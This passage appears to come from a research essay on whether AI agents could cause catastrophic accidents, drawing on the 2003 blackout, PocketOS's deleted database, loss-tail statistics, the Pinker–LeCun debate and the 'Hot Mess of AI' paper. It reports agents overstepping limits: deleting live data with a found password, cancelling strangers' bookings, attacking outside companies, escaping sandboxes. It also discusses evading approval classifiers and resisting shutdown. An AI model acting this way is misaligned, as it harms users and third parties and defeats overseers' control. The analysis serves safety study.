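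An agent's goal also affects whether it would stop a cascade that had already begun. Suppose an agent could prevent a possible blackout by disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand, and its own customers use 6,000 megawatts in total. If it counts only its own customers, disconnecting the demand is worthwhile when the chance of a blackout is above 25%. If it counts everyone in an area the size of the one affected by the 2003 blackout, the threshold is only about 2.4%. At a 10% chance, an agent that counts only its own customers would leave the demand connected and risk a blackout across the whole area.

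A well-designed agent could also have helped in 2003. Neighboring companies were receiving accurate data about FirstEnergy's lines all afternoon. An agent that compared this data with the phone calls might have recognized the emergency while there was still time to act.

### How much control do AI agents have now?

Grid operators mainly use AI for forecasts, advice and planning. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of electricity demand in Texas, describes its approach in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). It currently uses machine learning to forecast the charge in batteries and the demand from large flexible users, and to detect unusual prices. It hopes that AI will give its operators recommendations in real time. It considers language models promising as supporting tools with expert oversight, but not reliable enough for critical applications.

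The uses reported in 2026 are similar:

- ERCOT is working with MIT on machine learning for planning new grid connections, as Walton (2026), in *Machine Learning Curves*, reports. The grid operator PJM and the utility Duke Energy use AI for parts of the same process, according to Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster*.
- Utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first, according to Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*.
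- New York's utilities use it for inspections, outage modeling and customer service, as King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, describes.

An AI system that only gives advice can still do harm. If its demand forecasts are consistently too low and operators trust them, the operators will keep too little spare capacity.

AI may also move closer to live control of the grid. The US Department of Energy is funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time (Larson, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, 2026). New York will require utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year (The News International, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*, 2026). The state's regulators see new risks to critical infrastructure (Walton, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, 2026). One expert told Wilden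 that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had done or why. They might therefore struggle to find the cause of an accident.

Agents seem to have more direct control in cloud computing. Conventional automation already changes live systems without human approval, and if the Financial Times is right, some AI agents have had the same permissions as engineers. In finance, ordinary programs place orders without a person approving each one, as Knight Capital's did. There is less public evidence about how much control AI agents have over trading or industrial plants.

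### Which safeguards work without the agent?

A safeguard is independent of an agent if it still works when the agent is wrong and the agent cannot change it. Several kinds exist, but all of them had gaps in 2003 or 2025:

| Safeguard | How it limits damage | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | Disconnect equipment using local measurements | Treated overloads as faults and sped up the 2003 cascade |
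| Automatic load-shedding | Disconnects some customers when voltage or frequency falls | FirstEnergy had none that would have acted in time |
| Manual operation | Lets people disconnect customers or switch off automation | FirstEnergy's operators did not know that they needed to act |
| Separate networks and regions | Keep a failure on one side of a boundary | Some AWS functions elsewhere depended on the failed region |

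A safeguard's independence also depends on how people set up access. A relay acts without instructions from an agent, but an agent that can edit the relay's settings remotely could still disable it. Manual control helps only if staff can see the system's state without relying on the agent's reports. A backup that copies everything from the main system, as FirstEnergy's backup server did, is not independent either.

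### How large could the loss be?

The 2003 blackout left some places without power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. It cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion, according to estimates the Task Force collected, which is four to ten times the financial threshold for a catastrophe used here. A reckless agent with direct control of a large grid could plausibly cause a loss of this size. An agent that only forecasts demand is much less likely to, because people and relays can catch its mistakes before they affect the power lines.

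Losses of $1 trillion would be much harder to reach, because a blackout would have to cost 100 times the highest estimate for the one in 2003. If costs rose in proportion to the number of people affected and the length of the outage, it might affect seven times as many people for about 14 times as long, leaving most of North America without power for weeks. Costs would probably rise faster as water, food and fuel ran short, so a shorter blackout might be enough.

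A blackout would usually last that long only if something prevented people from restoring the power. In 2003, automatic protection shut down many generators before they suffered serious damage, so they could be restarted. An agent that disabled this protection could do far more harm than one that only cut lines, because it could let large generators and transformers be damaged, and these can take months or years to replace.

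At AWS, people ended the cascade by reducing the load and switching off automation. A cascade on a power grid usually ends when it reaches stronger parts of the network, or when the grid splits into areas that can balance their own supply and demand. The Task Force concluded that people cannot stop such a cascade once it has begun. Switching off the agent that started it would not stop it either, because the overloaded lines would keep failing. A reckless agent's willingness to accept correction is therefore of little use during the few minutes the cascade lasts. It is more useful in the months beforehand, when people could order the agent to restore spare capacity, and afterwards, when they can rebuild without the agent working against them.

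## Do small accidents today predict catastrophic ones later?

AI agents have not yet caused anything close to the 2003 blackout. A simple argument for expecting larger accidents is that agents already cause accidents, and they are gaining wider permissions, working faster and growing in number.

The first steps are well supported. Agents have deleted live databases, and people use AI far more than they did. In the insurance report *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew by about 350% a year. Over those two years, incidents rose about fourfold and usage about 20-fold, so the rate of incidents per use fell by about 80%. They warn that the data are noisy and cover misuse and harmful chatbot answers as well as accidents.

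The last step is weaker, because more accidents do not necessarily include bigger ones. Whether they do depends on how quickly accidents become rarer as the losses grow.

### How rare are the largest losses?

Suppose agents cause 10,000 accidents that each cost more than $1 million. If the losses follow a power law, the chance that one of these accidents costs more than x dollars is

(1,000,000 ÷ x)^α

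The tail index, α, sets how quickly large losses become rare. If α is 1, a loss ten times as large is a tenth as likely. If α is 2, it is a hundredth as likely.

| Tail index (α) | Expected accidents above $10 million | Above $100 million | Above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1,995 | 398 | 79 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 316 | 10 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |

A short record of accidents isn't enough to tell which row applies. Among the first 30 accidents, we would expect three above $10 million if α is 1 and about one if α is 1.5. Random variation could easily obscure that difference, even though the expected number of catastrophes differs by a factor of about 30 between the two values of α.

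The closest measurements come from cyber losses. In *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023) separated malicious incidents from negligent ones, such as system errors and accidental disclosures. For financial losses from negligence, they estimated a tail index of 0.64 in one database and 1.15 in another. Applied to the 10,000 accidents, the first index implies about 120 catastrophes and the second about four. Each estimate is based on only a few dozen large losses. The 95% confidence interval for the second index runs from 0.66 to 1.64, which corresponds to a range from about 105 catastrophes down to 0.1.

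When the tail index is 1 or lower, the theoretical average loss is infinite. Real losses have a ceiling, but the average of past losses is still a poor guide to future ones, because a single record loss can exceed all earlier losses combined. Eling and colleagues also found that financial losses from negligence tended to be smaller after 2018, while the tail stayed about as heavy or became slightly heavier. A run of mostly small accidents is therefore not very reassuring.

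Other studies disagree about the shape of the tail. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) found that the number of people whose personal data was lost in each incident follows a power law with an index of about 0.7. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme* found that financial losses fit a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses form a bell curve. A lognormal tail eventually thins faster than any power law, but the number of catastrophes still depends on how widely the losses are spread. If two-thirds of losses are within a factor of 7 of Cyentia's typical loss of $200,000, then 10,000 accidents above $1 million would include about 0.3 above $1 billion. If the factor is 12, they would include about 12 accidents above $1 billion.

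People can also change how heavy the tail is. *Designing Organizations for Cyber Security Resilience* (2016) examined 60,767 security incidents at one large organization and found that the effort needed to resolve them had a tail index of about 1.5. The distribution became less skewed over six years, which suggests that the organization got better at containing its worst incidents.

Trout and colleagues think the tail of the distribution of AI losses is getting heavier. They contrast a chatbot that invented an airline's refund policy in 2022 with the wrongful death lawsuits over chatbots in 2025. But the largest loss tends to grow with the number of incidents even when the distribution stays the same. With a tail index of 1, four times as many incidents make the largest loss about four times as large. A death is much more than four times as bad as a refund, but a few selected chatbot cases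 can't establish a trend for agents.

These calculations also assume that large accidents work like small ones. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models systems in which small random changes near a threshold can cause a sudden jump in damage. The three power lines in the previous section behave like this. Years of minor faults at a low load would not show what one fault would do at a higher load.

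### Do minor injuries predict deaths?

People in industrial safety have had a similar debate since 1931. That year H. W. Heinrich, a pioneer of accident prevention, estimated that out of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Many safety managers concluded that reducing minor accidents would reduce deaths proportionally.

Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, gives several reasons to doubt this:

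- Nobody can check the ratio, because Heinrich's original research is missing.
- Heinrich first wrote that all 330 accidents had the same cause. Later editions described them as accidents of the same kind involving the same person, with no explanation for the change.
- A "major" injury was almost anything that needed more than first aid, so the ratio was never about deaths.
- Between 1999 and 2003, US compensation claims above $50,000 fell only about a fifth as much as claims below $2,000.

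Minor and fatal accidents can also have different causes. A former safety director at General Motors recalls in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* that the hazards that killed workers were unrelated to those that caused sprains and strains. Marriott goes further in *Triangular fallacy*, arguing that there are few, if any, causal links between minor accidents and major ones.

BP made this mistake before an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. CBS News reported that an independent panel concluded BP had greatly reduced personal injuries and wrongly took this as a sign that its refining processes were safe. Injury rates don't measure whether safety equipment works. According to the US Department of Energy (2007), alarms and gauges that could have warned of the danger did not work because nobody had repaired them.

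The best evidence that small accidents do predict worse ones comes from a US government study of 27,446 mining sites from 2000 to 2012, described in ISHN's *The safety triangle*. Less serious accidents at a mine helped predict later deaths there. Milder accidents were weaker predictors, as Heinrich's triangle implies, when the researchers measured severity by days of work lost, but not when they used the regulator's own severity categories.

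Small accidents can thus reveal a badly run site even if the ratio of small accidents to severe ones isn't fixed. Manuele also accepts that frequent accidents may predict severe ones when they involve a source of high energy, such as a powered vehicle. For AI agents, the equivalent is control over something important. An agent's badly formatted report is weak evidence about the risk to power grids. The incident in which an agent used a stray password to delete PocketOS's live data is much more informative, because the same conduct could cause a far larger loss at a larger company.

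### What turns an accident into a catastrophe?

An agent's accident is most likely to become a catastrophe when four conditions hold together:

- The agent has wide permissions, or controls one thing on which many lives or a great deal of money depend.
- Nobody can undo what it does.
- The damage spreads faster than people can respond.
- No independent limit stops it.

The flight-control software MCAS met all four conditions on the two flights that crashed. PocketOS's accident took nine seconds and no limit stopped it, but the hosting company had another copy of the data, and the business was small.

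These conditions tend to occur together, much as layered safeguards can fail together. For example, a single administrator password may let an agent change thousands of machines at once, delete their backups and switch off the limits.

### Actions that nobody can undo

If a company's database is deleted but it has a separate backup, it loses only the latest changes and the time it takes to restore the rest. Suppose the company makes a backup every hour, needs four hours to restore it and loses $50,000 for each hour of downtime. The accident costs about $200,000, plus up to an hour of missing records. To lose $1 billion at that rate, the company would have to be offline for more than two years.

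Other actions have no such limit:

| Action | Who can reverse it | What may stay lost |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting data that has a separate backup | The owner | Recent changes and business lost during the repair |
| Sending a bank transfer to the wrong account | The banks, if the money is still there | Whatever the recipient has already moved |
| Sending cryptocurrency to a stranger | Only the recipient | The whole payment |
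| Publishing private records | Nobody, once someone has copied them | The privacy of everyone in them |
| Releasing toxic gas, or water from a dam | Nobody | Lives and property nearby |

Even a perfect repair doesn't undo the harm done before it, as PocketOS's customers found. A hospital that recovers its records after a day can't go back and treat the patients it turned away.

A delay can make a final action reversible for a while. If a bank holds an agent's large payments for 24 hours, the owner can cancel a mistaken one, but only if somebody reviews the payments in that time. Delays don't suit emergencies, where waiting can cause irreversible harm. If a grid operator delays cutting power to some customers, the whole grid may fail.

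Irreversible actions seem to be a small part of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classed 0.8% of agents' actions as irreversible and found that people supervised 73%, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). Many of the irreversible actions may be as minor as sending an email. Asking a person to approve only irreversible actions would cause few interruptions, but recognizing them in advance is difficult. For example, PocketOS's founder did not know that the password the agent found could delete anything.

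### What keeps losses small?

Narrow permissions limit the loss, whatever the agent intends or believes. An agent that can delete only its own files can't destroy a colleague's, and one with a $500 spending limit can't lose a million dollars. Backups and delays also limit losses without anyone having to predict the mistake.

Approval steps depend more on people's attention. Claude Code asks users to approve each action by default, which becomes tiresome on long tasks. Developers have started to automate some approvals. Anthropic offers a mode that allows actions such as reading files and uses a classifier to check riskier ones. The classifier blocks an agent that tries, for example, to post a possibly confidential script on an outside website or to skip a safety check that has just failed.

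Cursor, which makes another coding agent, reports that its automatic reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. People may look more carefully at requests when they receive fewer of them. However, the reviewer first explains the block to the agent so that it can try something safer, and a reckless agent might use the explanation to find a way around the block.

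Live monitoring can catch behavior that tests miss. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argue that developers should rely less on tests before release and more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and regular renewal of an agent's permissions. Their main evidence is that Mythos Preview's most worrying behavior appeared only after the model had passed a 24-hour review. However, human monitors are too slow to stop an agent that can delete everything in nine seconds, unless the monitoring system can also block actions automatically.

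People can also reduce severe accidents by studying them directly. Trout and colleagues describe how American insurers and anesthesiologists pooled malpractice claims and used them to develop safer practices. Deaths from anesthesia fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. The share of claims that involved death or permanent brain damage also fell, from 56% to 32%.

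Finally, some newer models cause fewer accidents per task. If the accident rate fell tenfold and nothing else changed, the expected number of catastrophes would also fall tenfold, but people tend to use a more reliable model differently.

### How a more reliable agent can carry more risk

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far, but said it probably also posed the greatest risk from misalignment. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in more danger by leading them on harder climbs. People give a more capable model more freedom and watch it less closely. Such a model can also do more harm when it fails, and its methods are harder for an ordinary user to follow.

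Invented figures show how this could work:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 million | 3 million |
| Accident rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Number of accidents | 100 | 30 |
| Average loss per accident | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Total loss | $1 million | $3 million |

A company that counted only accidents would see them fall by 70% while its losses tripled. BP's managers had similar reasons for confidence before the Texas City explosion.

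There is some evidence that people give agents more freedom as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* summarizes Anthropic's figures for Claude Code. About 20% of the time, new users let the agent work without approving each action. By their 750th session, they do so over 40% of the time. Some of the longest stretches of unsupervised work nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic attributes the change to growing trust, but notes that some users may just be adjusting the default settings to their taste.

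Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so they may be watching more closely for problems instead of routinely approving actions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* also suggests that people still give models less freedom than the models can handle.

However, experience with everyday tasks is weak evidence about rare disasters. A user who has completed 750 sessions without an accident can be 95% confident only that the accident rate is below about one in 250 sessions. If the agent had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in each session, the user would almost certainly never see a sign of it.

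Verma and Tkeshelashvili object to the comparison with a mountain guide because climbers choose their risks. They think people are more like passengers on a plane whose engine is AI. This difference makes the problem more serious, although the arithmetic stays the same. The person who decides how much freedom an agent gets may not be the person it harms. For example, a utility's managers may not live in the region their agent blacks out.

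### What do forecasts predict?

Trout and colleagues come closest to forecasting accidents of this kind. They expect losses to extend beyond money and data to property damage, environmental damage and bodily injury as agents start to work in buildings, vehicles and factories. They also warn that rare, severe events could account for most of the losses if nobody works to prevent them. Over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, which raises the risk that many will fail together. Trout works for a company that specializes in insuring AI risks and has an interest in people taking the subject seriously.

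The report gives no probability for a catastrophic accident, and its largest scenarios include bioterrorism and loss of control as well as accidents. According to the report, companies that use agents could have billions of dollars of insurance cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate. Insurers could still manage losses of that size.

Past cyber disasters are a rough comparison. The Loop's *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes* lists 21 wide-reaching events since 1998 that cost more than $800 million, or fewer than one a year. It relies on public estimates and leaves out disasters that hit a single company, such as the $1.4 billion loss at the credit agency Equifax. A billion-dollar accident caused by agents would be consistent with this record, especially if agents gain direct control of systems that many companies share. But we can't estimate how likely such an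 accident is from the small ones so far.

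## Would an agent able to cause a catastrophe be too competent to cause one by accident?

Some prominent skeptics argue that an agent able to cause a catastrophe with its wide permissions would also understand enough to avoid causing one.

### The skeptical argument

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, considers an AI system that is given the goal of maintaining the water level behind a dam and floods a town because it does not care who drowns. He calls such scenarios "self-refuting" because they require an AI brilliant enough to rewire human brains, "yet so imbecilic that it would wreak havoc" by misunderstanding a simple request. He argues that intelligence includes the ability to balance conflicting goals and to work out what a speaker means, so a highly intelligent system must have both abilities.

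Pinker also doubts that people clever enough to build such a system would give it control without testing it. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for AI research, agreed in a 2019 online discussion reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He wrote that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and compared doing so to building cars without brakes.

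LeCun, who then worked at Facebook, noted that the company had once chosen what to show people by maximizing clicks, and later dropped this goal. He took this to show that people can correct a bad goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that Facebook had put the wrong goal into a system that was "not super-smart but it is super-powerful". Both points are fair, and the outcome depends on how much damage the system does before people correct the goal.

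LeCun has not changed his position. In October 2026 he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blamed recent incidents with rogue agents on leaks in the sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers test AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). Leaks explain how the agents got out, but not why they kept going. And if skilled developers built leaky sandboxes, they could also leave out the safeguards that would make an agent stop.

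Both skeptics are mainly arguing against human extinction and AI takeover, and their arguments don't rule out smaller disasters. LeCun expected mistakes with AI like those with early jetliners, some of which lost their wings. Such a crash can kill dozens of people, which counts as a catastrophe here. Pinker points out that deaths from accidents fell by more than 95% over the twentieth century, partly because governments and engineers learned from accident statistics, which they could do only after people had died.

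### Knowing what people want and acting on it

A common reply to Pinker is that understanding a wish does not make an agent want to fulfill it. People often illustrate this with a genie that knows exactly what its master means but does not care.

An AI can understand the request "be friendly" and still act on a different goal that it acquired during its development. The skeptic leaves out this possibility in arguing that an AI too stupid to understand the request is too stupid to be dangerous, and that people can simply tell an AI that does understand it to be friendly. An AI with a different goal may later become clever enough to see that its designers meant something else, but this will change its behavior only if it already cares what they meant.

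Pinker's own essay supports this reply. It argues that a superintelligent machine need not want to dominate anyone, because "being smart is not the same as wanting something". By the same reasoning, a smart machine need not want what people want. Skill at balancing goals also doesn't help if the agent gives one of them no weight. The grid agent in the first section could balance costs and outages perfectly and still leave the neighboring region without power, because it gives that region no weight.

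The genie argument dates from a time when many people expected programmers to write an AI's goals by hand. Today's language models learn what people mean from huge amounts of text, and developers then train them to follow instructions. That makes crude misreadings, like the one in Pinker's dam example, much less likely.

Agents still do things their users would not want. Schneier and Raghavan, in *AIs as Modern Genies*, describe an agent that booked its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. They propose measuring how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant, which they call a "genie coefficient". In their view, AI does not yet grasp the unstated context that makes a request sensible.

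But in many cases the agent probably has the understanding and does not use it. A current language model would very likely say no if asked whether a gym member would want it to cancel strangers' bookings. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7, it always conceded that nobody had given it permission to attack a real company. Greater capability should fix a lack of understanding, but it won't necessarily fix a failure to act on that understanding. A genie coefficient would not distinguish between these two problems, because it measures only what the agent did.

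### Power without foresight

An agent could also be brilliant at engineering and hopeless at understanding people, if Pinker is right that intelligence is "a contraption of gadgets", each suited to particular problems. He compares the AI systems of 2019 to an idiot savant.

Language models are much more general than the systems Pinker had in mind, but their abilities remain uneven. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* notes that models that outperform people on advanced math sometimes fail at elementary problems or answer a question correctly only when it is worded in a particular way.

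LeCun also describes AI as uneven. At an event in Seoul in October 2026, he said that, outside math and software development, current AI only reproduces knowledge that people have already accumulated, and that it does not understand the real world well enough. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that he offered this as a reason not to fear an AI takeover. That argument is less reassuring about accidents, because software controls payments, pumps and power lines. An agent that is excellent at software but poor at predicting real-world events could do great damage without foreseeing it.

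An agent's foresight may lag behind its power to act because foresight is harder to train. A developer can check within seconds whether a program runs, but may need months to learn that the program harmed somebody at another company.

An agent's power also doesn't have to come from its intelligence. LeCun said in 2019 that a virus is far less intelligent than a person but can still kill one. He meant that something simple could defeat a superintelligent machine, but the remark also applies to a simple system with important permissions. MCAS, an automated flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX, helped cause two fatal crashes without any general intelligence.

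### Is there a dangerous middle range?

Catastrophic accidents seem most likely at some intermediate level of ability, because an agent that can do very little can't cause a catastrophe, and one that foresees and avoids every harm won't.

A simple invented model shows when that would be true. Suppose an agent could finish its task faster by taking a harmful shortcut. An agent with ability a manages to carry out such shortcuts in a share a of cases, and it foresees the harm in the same share of cases. When it does foresee the harm, it goes ahead anyway with probability r. If these chances are independent, the chance of an accident is

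a × [(1 − a) + a × r]

| Ability (a) | Accidents if it always stops when it foresees harm (r = 0) | Accidents if it goes ahead 20% of the time | Accidents if it goes ahead 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 9% | 10% |
| 30% | 21% | 23% | 26% |
| 50% | 25% | 30% | 40% |
| 70% | 21% | 31% | 50% |
| 90% | 9% | 25% | 58% |
| 100% | 0% | 20% | 60% |

In this model, the agent that always stops is most dangerous at 50% ability and perfectly safe at 100%, as the skeptics would predict. The agent that goes ahead 60% of the time keeps getting more dangerous as its ability rises. Once r reaches 50%, danger no longer peaks at a middle level of ability. An agent with r at 100% gives no weight to harm, much like the one in the theorem of Marklund and colleagues, and its accident rate rises in step with its ability.

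Uneven competence raises the accident rate in the middle range. If the agent that always stops foresees only a share a² of harms, its accident rate peaks at about 38% instead of 25%.

Nobody has measured these curves for real agents. Today's agents could well be in a middle range for accidents caused by ignorance, since they can run a company's servers but sometimes confuse a live database with a test one. The model also gives every accident equal weight, but more capable agents can cause larger accidents, so expected damage may peak at a higher level of ability than the number of accidents does.

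### Do smarter systems behave more consistently?

The skeptics also assume that a highly capable agent would not do disastrous things at random. Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher, questioned this in 2023 with the "hot mess theory", which holds that more intelligent things tend to behave less coherently. To test it, he asked five volunteers to rank 60 AI models, organisms, people and organizations by intelligence, and six others to rank them by how well their behavior fitted a single, consistent set of goals.

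Among AI models, living creatures and organizations alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the rankers were few, had similar backgrounds and disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein also admits that people may mistake intelligent creatures' plans for incoherence because those plans are harder to understand.

An agent can become less coherent without becoming less effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an entity's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share of that capability it applies coherently. If capability triples while the share falls from 80% to 60%, effectiveness still more than doubles.

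### How *The Hot Mess of AI* measured inconsistency

Sohl-Dickstein was also one of the researchers behind *The Hot Mess of AI*, which replaced opinions with measurements. Hägele and colleagues split each model's error over repeated attempts into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0% (the model always makes the same mistake) to 100% (its mistakes are purely inconsistent).

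Suppose a grid agent should keep 100 megawatts of spare capacity. Four versions of the agent get this wrong in different ways:

| Capacity the agent keeps, in megawatts | Average squared error | Part from bias | Part from variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 90 or 110, equally often | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 84 or 96, equally often | 136 | 100 | 36 | 26% |
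| 99 or 101, equally often | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models. They used several kinds of task:

- Multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge. In the main results, the Claude and OpenAI models gave a probability for each option, so that they could express doubt.
- Programming problems. The researchers recorded which automated tests each attempt passed.
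- Questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training goals.

They generally collected at least 30 samples per question. For the multiple-choice questions, they showed the model ten different sets of worked examples and sampled three answers with each set.

Error-incoherence rose with longer reasoning, but this could be because hard questions take longer. So the paper also compared attempts at the same question, split at the median reasoning length. The longer attempts were still more inconsistent, even though the two halves were about equally accurate. The same was true of programming attempts that took more actions.

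A model may reason for longer when it is already confused, so this does not prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

In the Qwen3 family, total error fell as the models grew, but error-incoherence on the hardest questions stayed about the same or rose. The trend in error-incoherence was noisy.

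### Why failures might resemble industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues compare future AI failures to industrial accidents because they expect people to give models longer and harder tasks, on which their errors are less consistent. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

Averaging several answers reduces inconsistency. In an experiment with o4-mini, it divided the variance by roughly the number of answers averaged. But this is often impractical for agents, because some actions, such as opening a dam's gates, can't be undone and so can't be tried several times and averaged.

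Sohl-Dickstein finds this kind of failure somewhat reassuring because erratic behavior should be obvious at every stage of development, whereas a system that pursues a subtly wrong goal may seem cooperative until its goal conflicts with what people want. Frequent errors should indeed be obvious, but a developer could easily miss an error that occurs once in a million attempts.

### The dispute over the results

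The strongest criticism is that the inconsistent share of a model's error doesn't show how much error the model makes. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* describes a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error is inconsistent, but it makes hardly any errors, so it could pursue a harmful goal very effectively. Similarly, the grid agent that keeps 99 or 101 megawatts has the highest possible error-incoherence but is by far the most reliable of the four.

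The critique also objects to the original paper calling its measure simply "incoherence". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is confused or works against itself, but on the paper's measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent. An agent could also vary its methods between attempts and still act sensibly each time.

One of the researchers replied that they agreed with some of these points and that their use of the word "coherence" had caused confusion. They said "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been more precise. They distinguished this from how few errors a model makes and from whether its errors within a single run are similar.

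The last of these may matter most for long tasks, because an agent that behaves differently between attempts can still persist dangerously in a mistake within one attempt. Claude Mythos 5 made different choices when researchers reran its security exercise from the same point, but in the original run it held to the same mistaken view for hundreds of actions.

The researchers then revised the paper and its accompanying blog post. They now call the measure "error-incoherence", and in the post they describe its link with longer tasks as their most robust finding. They narrowed their earlier claim that scale "doesn't imply supercoherence" to cover only whether errors become more consistent. They also acknowledge in the post that the method needs tasks with well-defined right answers, which limits what it can reveal about hidden or open-ended goals.

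They did not concede everything. In a later reply, they argued that the model in the critique's example would be relatively good news, because its bad behavior would be less likely to serve the same goal across different copies and times. This is a reasonable point about takeover, which would probably require many consistent steps, but it is less reassuring about accidents, since a single erratic action can be enough to cause one.

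The two sides also disagree about how model size affects consistency. The critique points out that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. In the reply, the researchers counted two of their three lines of evidence as clear support for a link between intelligence and inconsistency. But one was Sohl-Dickstein's opinion survey, and the other came from small models that the researchers had trained to imitate a simple optimizer. The third, from ordinary language models, is mixed. It suggests that size alone does not make errors consistent, but not that smarter models become erratic.

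### Which accidents should greater competence reduce?

Accidents caused by incoherence need different remedies from those caused by recklessness. A reckless agent would take the same shortcut again whenever it helped with its task and nothing stopped it. Real agents show a mixture of incoherence and recklessness, as in Anthropic's replays of coding sessions.

Greater competence should reduce accidents caused by incoherence or missing facts, but it may have much less effect on reckless accidents. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between a model's behavior and its training goal, and the gap between that goal and what its designers intended. They expect more capable models to have less variance and to follow their training goals more closely, but following a training goal more closely does not help if the goal is wrong.

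Suppose a model causes 100 accidents: 50 from erratic behavior, 30 from failure to learn the training goal, and 20 from a fault in the training goal. A more competent model with a tenth as many accidents of the first two kinds would cause 5 + 3 + 20 = 28. The skeptics would be right that competence had made the model much safer. But the faulty goal would now account for 71% of the accidents instead of 20%, and further gains in competence could prevent at most eight more.

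Competence might reduce recklessness indirectly, because a more capable agent gets stuck less often on a given task. Most of the Claude models in the security incidents attacked outsiders after their intended route had failed. A more capable agent may also find a safe method that a weaker one would miss. This benefit would shrink if people gave more capable agents harder tasks. But ability can also help an agent justify what it is already doing. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments for continuing its attack than less capable Claude models did.

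Which safeguards work also depends on the kind of accident. An operator could require three copies of an agent to agree before it disconnects a district. This should block most erratic decisions, because independent errors rarely coincide. The check would be practical for a few irreversible actions, but not for every step of a long task. It would not stop an agent whose goal gives no weight to the district, because all three copies would agree every time.

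## Do designs that curb power-seeking make agents more reckless?

Many proposals for making capable agents safe try to remove their reasons to seek power or resist shutdown, often by making the agent ignore something, such as the distant future or its own chance of being stopped. This can make the agent more reckless if what it ignores is closely tied to harm to people.

### Short horizons

An agent that discounts by 10% a day multiplies the value of a result by 0.9 for each day of delay. A result 90 days away counts for 0.9⁹⁰, or about 0.00008, of its full value. To this agent, 1,000 units of harm in 90 days count as about 0.08 units today, so a gain of one unit today outweighs them.

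The same discounting discourages power-seeking. Control that would bring in 1,000 units 90 days from now is also worth only 0.08 units today. Even if the agent could earn one unit a day forever, its whole future would be worth only 10 units today, so it would not give up more than that to avoid shutdown.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) take any goal that would lead an agent to accept shutdown in a new situation, and swap the reward for shutting down with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. They prove that the agent then avoids shutdown, but only if it discounts the future little enough. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects to their assumption that training is equally likely to produce the original goal or the altered one, because trained models usually apply what they have learned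 to new situations.

An agent with a short horizon still gives full weight to a blackout this afternoon, if its goal counts blackouts at all, but it gives little weight to damage that takes months to appear. A grid agent with this discount rate would stop trimming trees in spring to save money, even if the branches were certain to bring down a line in August. A strict deadline is worse in this respect, because the agent gives no weight to harm after the deadline.

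### Indifference to shutdown

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of betrayal. An ordinary AI would have a reason to take control of the detonator. Armstrong proposes adjusting the AI's values so that it expects to do equally well whether or not the explosives go off, which makes it behave as if they won't.

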